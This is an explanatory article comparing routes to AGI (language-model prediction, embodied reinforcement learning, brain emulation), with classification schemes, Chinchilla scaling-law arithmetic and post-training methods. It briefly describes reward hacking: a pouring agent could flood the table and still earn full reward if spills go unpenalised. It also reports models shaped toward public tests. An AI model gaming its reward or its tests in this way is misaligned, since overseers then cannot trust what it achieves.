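# Competing routes to AGI: information models, embodied models and brain emulation

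## What AGI is and what the three routes are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess engine, which can only play chess. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treats AGI as the ultimate goal of AI research, and the Chinese government sponsors work towards it. Researchers disagree about what kind of machine will achieve it. In 2023 Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), named three candidates: models that learn from vast amounts of recorded data, agents that learn by acting in a world, and computer copies of a biological brain.

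### Why people disagree about whether AGI exists

The term "AGI" has no settled meaning. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) describes how researchers still argue over whether it means anything coherent, while companies and governments make large decisions based on their own interpretations of it.

Whether Huang considers today's large models AGI depends on the definition. In a 2026 interview, translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said that if AGI means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as humans do, he thinks it already exists to a certain extent. He argues that today's models are more capable than many people and that they pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If AGI means AI with self-awareness, which Huang takes to be what the term meant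 in the 1990s, he thinks it has not arrived, or at least that the question is open.

The two definitions also differ in how researchers could test them. They can score a list of cognitive skills one at a time. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists understanding images and video, continual learning, planning, reasoning, transferring skills and creativity. (Hannas and colleagues prefer "general artificial intelligence", the literal translation of the standard Chinese term, because they associate "AGI" with emotion and consciousness, which a general system may not need.) There is no agreed test for self-awareness, so a dispute that depends on it could continue however capable the models become.

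In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis and Huang disagree partly because they define AGI differently, and human level is a higher bar than "a wide variety of tasks". They probably also disagree about how capable current systems are.

Older definitions also require physical skill. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that could read Shakespeare, tell a joke, grease a car and have a fight. Under the later "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has AGI when it can walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. A system that only produces text cannot meet definitions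 like these, so anyone who accepts one has already partly chosen a route. Likewise, someone who insists on self-awareness may find a copied brain more convincing than a language model, regardless of what either can do.

### Where the three-route scheme comes from

BAAI holds a large annual conference in Beijing. The 2023 meeting ran on 9 and 10 June, and the speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). On 13 June the Chinese portal Sohu carried an article by Liu Yangnan about the questions that AI leaders were disputing on the way to AGI. That article is the source from which Hannas and colleagues take Huang's scheme. Huang's three routes, as they summarise them, are:

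- "information models", which rest on big data and big computing;
- "embodied models", which learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error;
- brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain in a computer.

Their summary links only one organisation, BAAI itself, to a route. They say it has a major stake in brain emulation. BAAI was also developing information models. At the same conference, Huang presented its Aquila language models, which have 7 billion and 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

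Huang didn't treat the routes as rivals in 2023 either. In an interview published on the day the conference opened, he described large language models as "static emergence based on big data", meaning that their abilities come from a vast amount of data that doesn't change. He said that embodied systems gain new abilities by interacting with their surroundings, and that brain-inspired intelligence depends on complex dynamics. Hannas and colleagues interpret him as saying that AGI needs all of these together. By 2026, he was calling next-token prediction, the training method behind language models, the path to AGI.

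A brain emulation is a model of one particular brain that matches its structure and activity closely enough to behave as that brain would. It differs from brain-inspired AI, which borrows principles from neuroscience without copying any particular brain.

### Pouring a glass of water, three ways

The three routes to AGI differ in where the knowledge needed to do a task comes from. For example, someone who can pick up a jug and fill a glass nearly to the top without spilling knows, in some form, how hard to grip, how water moves when the jug tilts, and when to stop.

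**An information model** would get it from records of other people pouring. Engineers collect text, pictures and video, and cut all of it into small units called tokens. In text a token is a word or part of a word; in video it can stand for a patch of the image. The model then trains by next-token prediction. It receives the beginning of a sequence, assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and compares its guess with the token that really did. The usual penalty is

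$$-\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With the natural logarithm, a model that gave the right token a 50% chance pays 0.69, and one that gave it 90% pays 0.11. After each batch of guesses, the training program nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the penalty, and it repeats this over an enormous amount of data.

The model learns pouring as a pattern in which frames of a tilting jug tend to come before frames of a rising water level, and sentences about a full glass tend to come before sentences about putting the jug down. A model trained only on text has to rely on relations between words. Huang said in an interview that Geopolitechs published in English that AI has no body, so it can learn what symbols mean only from how they relate to one another. If the training data also includes recordings of robot arms, the arm's movements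 can become tokens too, and predicting the next token then amounts to choosing the next movement. Huang says BAAI did this with its Emu3 model and matched purpose-built robotics models on CALVIN, a test in which a robot arm carries out long chains of instructions. Engineers call such a system a vision-language-action model. Even this kind of model need not pour anything during training, because it learns from a log of what another arm did.

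**An embodied model** learns by pouring. The learner is an agent, meaning a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and here it controls an arm, either a real one or one in a simulator. In reinforcement learning the designer writes a reward, say one point for each millilitre that lands in the glass and minus two for each millilitre on the table. At first the arm moves more or less at random and most of the water goes on the table. The training program then adjusts the agent's parameters so that movements which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity it tries to increase is the expected total

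$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ the reward one step later and so on, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The sum matters because consequences come late. The spill happens a moment after the tilt that caused it, and the algorithm has to work out which earlier movement deserves the blame.

The agent makes its own data, including the results of its mistakes, so nobody has to collect recordings. But it spills a lot of water while learning, so designers often train it in simulation, where spills do no harm. The simulated water then has to behave like real water. Designers also have to get the reward right. If spills carry no penalty, the agent can flood the table and still earn the full reward, as long as the glass ends up full.

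**A brain emulation** would need no lessons in pouring if the emulated brain belonged to someone who already knew how. The brain works through neurons, cells that receive signals from other cells and send a brief electrical pulse when the combined input is strong enough. A synapse is the junction where one neuron affects another, and it can be strong or weak. Learning changes synapses and neurons (their ability to change is called plasticity), so a practised pourer's skill lies largely in the current state of that person's synapses.

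To copy a person's brain, researchers would first map its connectome, the full wiring diagram of neurons and the synapses that join them. They would also need to find out how strongly each synapse acts and how each type of neuron responds, which the wiring diagram alone does not show. They would then run all of this as a computer model connected to a camera and an arm. If the copy were good enough, it would pour the way the original person does. Without plasticity, it could still pour but could never get used to a new jug.

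No one has done anything like this for a human. KeAi's *Convergence of Brain-Inspired AI and AGI* (2023) says the human brain has over 86 billion neurons, each able to form up to 10,000 synapses, which puts the upper limit at around 860 trillion connections. Work on far smaller animals is under way, and some of it combines routes. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, describes BAAI's digital worm, which has a simulated nervous system and body and uses reinforcement learning to produce movements in a liquid environment with food. Its structure therefore comes from biology, but reward shapes its behaviour. Vision-language-action models also combine routes, because they control robots but are trained like information models.

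None of the three routes requires anyone to write down the rules of intelligence, or even of a task such as pouring. Huang contrasts this with AI before 2018, when he says designers controlled every piece of the logic. He compares current AI to early aircraft, which flew before aerodynamics could fully explain why.

### Where the routes part

The oldest dispute is about data. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the 2023 conference that systems trained only on text have no knowledge of the underlying reality and cannot acquire a large part of human knowledge. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice (Synced summarized the talk). In the glass of water example, the dispute is whether a model can learn how water behaves by watching enough of it or has to tip the jug and see what happens. Huang's answer has shifted somewhat. In 2024 he said that static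 data was not enough and that systems must also take in input from several senses in real time. In the 2026 interview he put more weight on adding new kinds of recorded data. He said that language data is running out, but that scientific measurements, down to the interactions of atoms and molecules, could keep the same method improving.

Supporters of information models would mostly say that AGI doesn't require copying the brain beyond the loose resemblance that artificial neural networks already have. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, who head two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, want to copy more. Hannas and colleagues quote them on replacing resource-intensive training algorithms with learning rules closer to those of real synapses, and report their complaint that today's networks grow by adding neurons and layers while ignoring the brain's many cell types and modular structure. Their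 approach still only borrows selected features from the brain, whereas full emulation assumes that the details matter and that nobody yet knows which ones can be left out.

Safety depends in large part on whether people can look inside a system and understand what they find. The physicist Max Tegmark argued at the 2023 conference that artificial networks are much easier to study than brains, since researchers can examine every artificial neuron and every weight. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, calls large language models inherently uninterpretable. These views are compatible, because researchers can read every number in a model and still not know what the numbers do. A brain emulation would also be software, so researchers could measure it just as easily, but it would have the motives of the person who was copied, good or bad. The worry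 with an embodied agent is more ordinary, since it can break things while it learns.

Funders also have to decide whether to back one route or several. Hannas and colleagues fear a "monoculture" in the United States and Europe, where private money has gone overwhelmingly into language models. They argue that Western developers could be slow to change course if those models fall short of AGI. The argument for concentration is that large models are expensive and have progressed quickly, so funding other routes takes money away from a fast-moving one. The case for hedging is stronger if the leading route is more likely to stall.

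Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how the forecaster defines it and which route they expect to work. Under the looser of Huang's two definitions, it has already arrived. Someone with a stricter definition who expects information models to succeed can extrapolate from computing budgets and test scores. Someone who thinks only emulation will work has to guess instead how soon researchers can map and measure a human brain, and new language models provide very little evidence about that.

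## How researchers classify the paths to AGI

Huang's three routes are one of many classifications, and most of the others divide the field differently. Some researchers sort systems by how they handle knowledge, others by what people will use them for or which company built them, so the same system can fall into different categories. One example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), call it the high point of AI that learns from data. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls it a hybrid, because it used search to explore possible sequences of moves and neural networks to estimate which ones would win. Both descriptions are accurate, because Zhang and colleagues classify AlphaGo by the source of its knowledge and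 Bennett by the tools it used.

### What each scheme sorts by

Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI as a research field, sorts AGI designs by how they represent and process knowledge. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) describes four kinds: symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist.

A symbolic system works with explicit statements and rules. In the Cyc project, engineers expected to write at least a million everyday facts in a formal language, according to Pei Wang's online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, updated 2026). The most famous success of this approach is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. It used rules drawn from 700,000 games by masters and examined 200 million positions a second, according to Zhang and colleagues. A person can follow each step of a symbolic system's reasoning, but people also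 have to supply its knowledge. Chess is also an unusually easy setting, because every piece is visible and chance plays no part.

Emergentist designers expect reasoning to arise from many simple parts acting together, as in a neural network. Hybrid designers combine such parts with symbols. In ACT-R, a model of human thinking, if-then rules propose actions. When several rules fit the situation, the system uses a formula to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of each and picks the best. Whether a system is called a hybrid depends partly on its designers' preference. Soar, another long-running system, also mixes simple parts and symbols, but according to *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016), only ACT-R's designers call their system a hybrid.

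Universalists start with an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power, then look for versions that a real computer could run. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter designed. Shane Legg and Hutter also proposed a measure of an agent's intelligence, on which AIXI gets the highest possible score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program. No program can calculate $K$ in general, so nobody can build AIXI itself. Bennett also objects that the length of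 the shortest program depends on which machine runs it, and that with the right choice of machine any agent comes out as optimal.

Along with his categories, Goertzel originally claimed that nobody had achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a purely emergentist design. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (February 2022) repeated this claim and concluded that such designs could not produce AGI on their own until researchers understood how to get those abilities from them. ChatGPT appeared that November. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel classed language models as broadly emergentist and accepted that part of the old claim was no longer true. Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues still use all four categories in *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025).

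The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a broader classification in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wanted to know how any intellect could come to greatly exceed human performance in almost every field, so he classified the paths by what would become intelligent: AI software, an emulated brain, biologically enhanced people, people with brain-computer interfaces, and networks or organisations. Enhanced people would not be AGI, however intelligent they became. Most of the argument between LeCun and the supporters of language models falls within the first category, which covers all AI software.

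Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua University researcher who led the 2020 paper, divides the field into generations. The first was knowledge-driven symbolic AI, and the second was data-driven neural networks (connectionist AI). Zhang's team wants a third generation that combines them. As part of their case, they describe an image classifier that correctly labelled a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After the team added noise too faint for a person to notice, the classifier labelled the picture a dog with 99.99% confidence. They argue that such networks rely on recurring fragments of an image instead of meaningful parts, such as a dog's legs or head.

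They propose two ways to combine the generations. One keeps a layer of symbols above the layer that handles images and sound, and passes information up from the lower layer. The other turns words and facts into lists of numbers, so that a neural network can process everything together. The Alps result is good evidence that those classifiers were fragile, but weaker evidence that they needed symbols. The same team won a 2017 competition with a defence that was itself a neural network, though they add that later attacks soon break many defences.

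Zhang Yaqin (2024), in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of artificial intelligence"), sorts the paths by where people will apply large models. Zhang, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, distinguishes information intelligence (text, images, sound and video), physical intelligence (driverless cars, robots and power grids) and biological intelligence (brains, bodies and medicine). The names resemble Huang's, but biological intelligence here means connecting a large model to a living thing, which is quite different from brain emulation. Zhang expects large models to pass a "new Turing test" in these areas within 5, 10 and 20 years respectively.

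The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, classifies the paths by where improvement will come from. Its paper *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues, 2024) lists bigger language models, new functions such as planning and memory that developers can combine, and better chips, data centres, networks and energy supplies. These are hardly alternatives, because a company could pursue all three in one product, as the largest companies do.

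In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) treat pathways as history. Their main pathways are companies and their products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and they also trace how staff moved between firms. They look for small decisions that had large later effects, and for dead ends that show what the industry could have built instead. This approach explains better than the technical schemes how language models came to dominate, but it is little help in choosing between two techniques.

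| Scheme | Date | Sorts by | Categories | No category of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | 2014 | How the system handles knowledge | Symbolic, emergentist, hybrid, universalist | Embodied models, brain emulation |
| Bostrom | 2014 | What becomes intelligent | AI software, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, networks and organisations | Different kinds of AI software |
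| Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | Whether knowledge, data or both drive the system | Symbolic, connectionist, a third generation that joins them | Embodied models, brain emulation, evolution |
| Zhang Yaqin | 2024 | Where people apply large models | Information, physical and biological intelligence | Symbolic AI, brain emulation |
| Maykish and colleagues | 2024 | Where improvement comes from | Scaling, combined functions, underlying technology | Brain emulation; robotics is one item in a long list |
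| Fletcher and Khan | 2026 | Company and product history | Mainly the large AI developers, plus paths not followed and a "system of systems" | Individual techniques |

### Four systems that fit more than one route

Each of Huang's routes combines three features that can vary separately: where a system's data comes from, how it learns, and where its design comes from. An information model typically uses recorded data, next-token prediction and an engineered design. An embodied model also has an engineered design, but it generates its own data and learns from reward. A brain emulation differs from both mainly because its design comes from an animal. Many systems combine features of different routes.

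| System | Data | Learning | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning in software environments | Recorded text, then the results of its own actions | Prediction, then reward | Engineered |
| Robot run by a pretrained model | Recorded text and images, usually with logs of robot movements | Mostly prediction | Engineered |
| World model learned from video | Recorded video | Prediction | Engineered |
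| Simulated fly brain in a simulated body | Measurements of real flies | Possibly none in the brain; sometimes reward in the body's controls | Copied brain, engineered connections to the body |

The language model is probably the most important case, because leading developers now train their models partly by trial and error. It begins as an ordinary information model. Engineers then give it a task such as repairing a faulty program. It edits the code, runs the tests and reads the errors, and it receives a reward when the tests pass. A robot arm learns to pour water in much the same way. Whether this training makes the model embodied depends on why embodiment is thought to matter. *Four Paths to AI* (Connell and Livingston, 2007) gives the usual argument that a body makes a system deal with objects, space and uncertainty. A folder of code contains no physical objects or space, so by that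 argument the model is still disembodied. If embodiment matters because a system sees the consequences of its own actions, the model already has much of what the embodied route offers.

The opposite mismatch between learning method and data source is also possible. Qureshi and colleagues describe the Decision Transformer, which turns reinforcement learning into a prediction problem. The model receives a target reward and a record of events so far, and predicts the next action in a sequence that would earn that reward. It can learn this from logs of earlier attempts, without acting during training.

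The disagreement about the robot is over what counts as the core of the system. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) treats embodiment as something to add to a language model, along with memory, an understanding of cause and effect, and grounding (the connection between symbols and the things they stand for). On that view, the robot is an information model with a body attached. Zhang Yaqin would call it physical intelligence because it works in the physical world. His favourite example, the driverless car, is even harder to classify. Car makers have too few recordings of rare and dangerous situations, so he expects large models to generate realistic ones. A car trained on these would learn partly from events that no car had experienced.

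A world model predicts how a scene will change. It belongs with information models if it learned from video, but developers often want one so that an agent can practise inside it. The agent then learns by acting, as an embodied model does, although the results of its actions, such as how spilled water moves, are predictions the world model learned to make from video.

The simulated fly belongs with brain emulation because its wiring comes from real flies, and with embodied models because it senses and acts in a simulated world. This overlap affects how much a demonstration proves. If engineers use reinforcement learning to train the part that turns the brain's signals into leg movements, and the fly then walks well, the training is partly responsible, so the walking is only weak evidence that the copied brain is accurate.

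Bennett would drop categories based on learning method. He defines AGI as an artificial scientist, which would have to learn from examples, from reward and by planning, so he thinks assigning it to one of these makes no sense. He sorts by tool (search, approximation or a hybrid) and separately by what designers maximise: resources, simplicity, or the looseness of the constraints that a solution places on behaviour. In tests on binary arithmetic, choosing the loosest adequate rule generalised 110% to 500% better than choosing the simplest. These are small problems, and the results don't show that the same preference would improve a large model. Bennett is right that a finished AGI would probably use every method, but Huang's categories are more useful to a laboratory deciding whether to spend a limited budget on recordings or robots.

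### What Huang's scheme leaves out

Huang's scheme has no category for symbolic AI. The omission is defensible for purely symbolic systems, because hand-written knowledge has proved hard to scale. Zhang and colleagues compare building a usable store of common sense to a "Manhattan Project".

Hybrids are harder to leave out. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning to solve geometry problems, and Bennett also counts OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid because it adds structured reasoning steps to a neural network. Goertzel saw hybrid features in GPT-4 once it could pass questions to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does exact mathematics. A supporter of information models can reply that Wolfram Alpha is only a tool, like a person's calculator. The dispute is over whether designers must build in exact reasoning or a network can learn it. If networks can learn to follow rules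 reliably, hybrids may be only a temporary convenience. The prediction about complex language failed, so that possibility should be taken seriously.

Huang's scheme also has no separate category for evolutionary algorithms. These make many variants of a program, keep those that perform best, and mutate and recombine them to make the next generation. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, give them their own category, whereas Goertzel's later scheme puts them under emergentist designs. They could fit into Huang's embodied route, because they also work by trial and error, but the improvement happens across a population without any individual program having to learn, and it takes many individuals and generations.

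Groups of agents raise a different problem, because a group can do things that none of its members can do alone, even if every member is an information model. Qureshi and colleagues describe one design, the Natural Language-based Society of Mind, in which specialised models divide up a task and communicate in ordinary language. Fletcher and Khan ask more broadly which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence. Huang's scheme classifies the members adequately but doesn't cover how to organise them, which is a serious gap if organisation turns out to be what limits progress.

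### Who gains from the categories

Connell and Livingston said that a good catalogue of approaches would help people decide where to put time and money. That gives researchers a reason to care how approaches are classified, and many have proposed schemes in which their own work looks promising. Goertzel presents hybrids as a response to the weaknesses of the other approaches, and co-designed a hybrid system called OpenCog. Zhang Bo's paper draws many of its examples of third-generation AI from his own team's work. One of the three things Bennett proposes to maximise rests on a principle called "Bennett's Razor". Huang's scheme puts brain emulation on the same level as language models, and BAAI works on both. People tend to work on what they expect to succeed, so none of this shows bad faith, but an approach's place in its inventor's scheme is poor evidence for the approach.

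Different industries would benefit from the different paths in the policy group's classification. Maykish and colleagues say only a few laboratories can afford to keep scaling language models, but combining new functions leaves room for small and medium-sized companies. Their emphasis on underlying technology also gives chip makers, energy suppliers and governments a role. The group has separately called for the United States to dominate computing that combines several kinds of hardware.

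Definitions can bring more direct rewards. Fletcher and Khan call the AI companies' definitions of AGI political instruments, and they cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. The companies' agreement limited Microsoft's access to OpenAI's work after AGI, so declaring AGI had commercial consequences regardless of what the technology could do. Companies that sell language models also benefit when the public equates language models with AGI, as Wang says many people now do. Huang's scheme counters that confusion by including two other routes, but it doesn't help symbolic researchers get grants.

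## The case for information models

Supporters of information models argue that a model can't become very good at predicting data without learning about whatever produced it. They also argue that general methods using more computing have repeatedly beaten methods built around researchers' own knowledge. If both claims hold, AGI should come largely from training the same kind of model on more data with more computing. By late 2026, there were enough results to check much of this argument.

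### Why prediction might be enough

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a clear version of the argument about prediction in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Responding to the common criticism that next-token prediction is mere statistics, he argued that the statistics of text have causes. People's writing comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a model that predicts it well enough must have learned something about those too.

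Arithmetic shows how a model could come to learn rules from data. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A model that had learned to carry digits would need much less room than one that stored every answer separately, and it could also handle sums it had never seen. When the data is far larger than the model, training tends to favour learning the rule over storing the answers.

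Some researchers therefore describe large models as compressed versions of their data. Li (2025), in *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology*, notes that developers turn petabytes of data into a model of terabytes or less, roughly a thousandfold reduction. He also reports a stronger claim by the information theorist Li Ming, that a compressor which reached the theoretical limit would probably be AGI. That limit is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data, which is the $K$ in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Because $K$ can't be calculated, the claim describes an ideal and doesn't give developers a plan for building AGI.

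In an interview translated by Geopolitechs, Huang argues from biology that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future, as an animal does when it decides whether to flee. He gives much of the credit for today's language models to the transformer, the network design behind them, because it can relate any two tokens in a sequence. His example is *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a long Chinese novel in which guessing the next word may depend on a hint from dozens of chapters earlier.

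The weak point in the argument is the phrase "well enough". Sutskever describes what a nearly perfect predictor would have to know, but training lowers the penalty for wrong predictions gradually, and many of those gains come from learning shallow patterns in language. A model can learn that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" without learning what a capital is. So the argument shows that understanding helps a model predict, but not how much understanding a given amount of training will produce.

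Patel also asked whether a model that imitates people could ever do better than people. Sutskever thought it could, because a good enough model could extrapolate from ordinary people to how someone with exceptional insight would behave, even if no such person existed. This is speculative, and developers have since found a more direct method, rewarding models for correct answers.

### The bitter lesson

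Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He names two such methods, search and learning.

His explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. A team has a roughly fixed amount of computing power during a single research project, so the easiest way to improve a system is to build in expert knowledge. A few years later much more computing power is available, and the hand-built parts often make the extra power harder to use.

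In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program that relied on deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech-recognition competition in which statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers found the losing approach more satisfying.

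These four examples were chosen in hindsight, and not all of them are pure cases. Deep Blue, the chess program, also used rules drawn from masters' games. Sutton doesn't say how long "the long run" is, so a believer can answer any failure by asking for more time. Still, the pattern has continued since 2019. Goertzel's claim that no purely emergentist system had mastered complex language went against this pattern, and ChatGPT proved it wrong within months after it was last repeated.

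The lesson doesn't favour information models over every rival, and Sutton doubts they are a good example of it. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models use enormous amounts of computing but also build in human knowledge, and that they may run out of internet data. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested starting with a language model and adding experience afterwards. Sutton accepted that this could work in principle, but said that in past cases researchers became attached to the human knowledge and lost to people who hadn't used it.

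So far the evidence favours Patel. The strongest systems of 2026 learned first from human text and then from practice. Alex Albert, an Anthropic employee quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), expects the same approach to extend further and predicts that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too".

### What more computing buys

Scaling laws quantify the benefit of extra computing. They are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data and the computing used to train it. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times more computing make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more data. Developers then built very large models and trained many of them on about 300 billion tokens.

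Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a poor use of the computing. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the average penalty $-\log p$ per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training data.

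The team tested their conclusions by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of about 14% would have the same loss as Chinchilla. Gopher, an older model, used the same computing budget to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of about 1.99. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

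The published constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the lead authors confirmed. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also made the fit worse. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

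| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of an ideal predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Added by Chinchilla's limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Added by its limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total with ten times the parameters and ten times the data | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The correction barely changes the totals, but it means further scaling could lower Chinchilla's loss by at most about 0.16, rather than the 0.25 implied by the published constants. The last row needs roughly 100 times as much computing as Chinchilla, since the computing needed for training is approximately proportional to $N \times D$.

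The main recommendation, to increase model size and data together, has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and still found the guidance robust. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-examined the original chart and found that the uncertainty in a key exponent was over 40 times wider than Hoffmann's team had reported, but the paper's central estimate also supports scaling the two equally.

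Developers now deliberately train models on more than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

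Lower loss is also different from general ability. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with difficult reasoning, so a wrong digit that ruins a long calculation hardly changes the loss. Ability can rise suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 60%. Hannas and colleagues cite research that traces some apparent leaps in ability to all-or-nothing scoring like this. They treat it as a point against scaling, but a user who needs the whole answer still benefits from the rise from 11% to 60%.

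### Rewarding correct answers

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of data. The resulting model continues text, including bad text. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's judgements of the model's responses and use them to train a second model, which predicts how much people would like a given response. The main model writes more responses, the second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. As Sutskever told Patel in 2023, people supply the judgements, but the AI generates most of the data in this stage.

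A newer stage of training uses problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics with a known solution or code with tests. Sutskever described it in a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model works on a problem for thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before submitting a solution, which a program grades. Training then uses that one score to adjust the likelihood of every step in the attempt. If the solution was right, even useless steps become slightly more likely, so the method needs many attempts to separate good steps from bad ones.

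Pretraining makes this possible because it gives the model a reasonable first guess. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, developers have one success to reinforce, whereas a model producing random text would probably never solve it. Once reinforcement starts, the quality of human writing on a subject no longer limits how good the model can become, because the grader rewards any correct solution, including ones no person has thought of.

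Checkable problems also have drawbacks. Somebody has to build them, and Sutskever suspects that developers take inspiration from the public tests on which they want to look good. He compares the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but may have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. He also said, based on online posts, that developers now use more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If so, the Chinchilla formula covers a shrinking part of what makes a model capable.

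### Huang's change of position

Huang previously thought AGI needed a combination of several routes. In the 2026 interview that Geopolitechs translated, he calls next-token prediction (the autoregressive route) the only universal path for all kinds of data.

The two positions overlap. In 2024 he wanted systems to take in several senses in real time, and he still wants images, video and robot actions in the training data. But he now thinks a single training procedure can cover what he used to assign to other routes. He doesn't explain how predicting a record of events would replace acting and seeing the results, which in 2023 he described as a separate source of new abilities. Part of his evidence is Emu3, BAAI's own model, so he has a stake in the answer. He also says extending the method beyond language is still a belief that needs testing.

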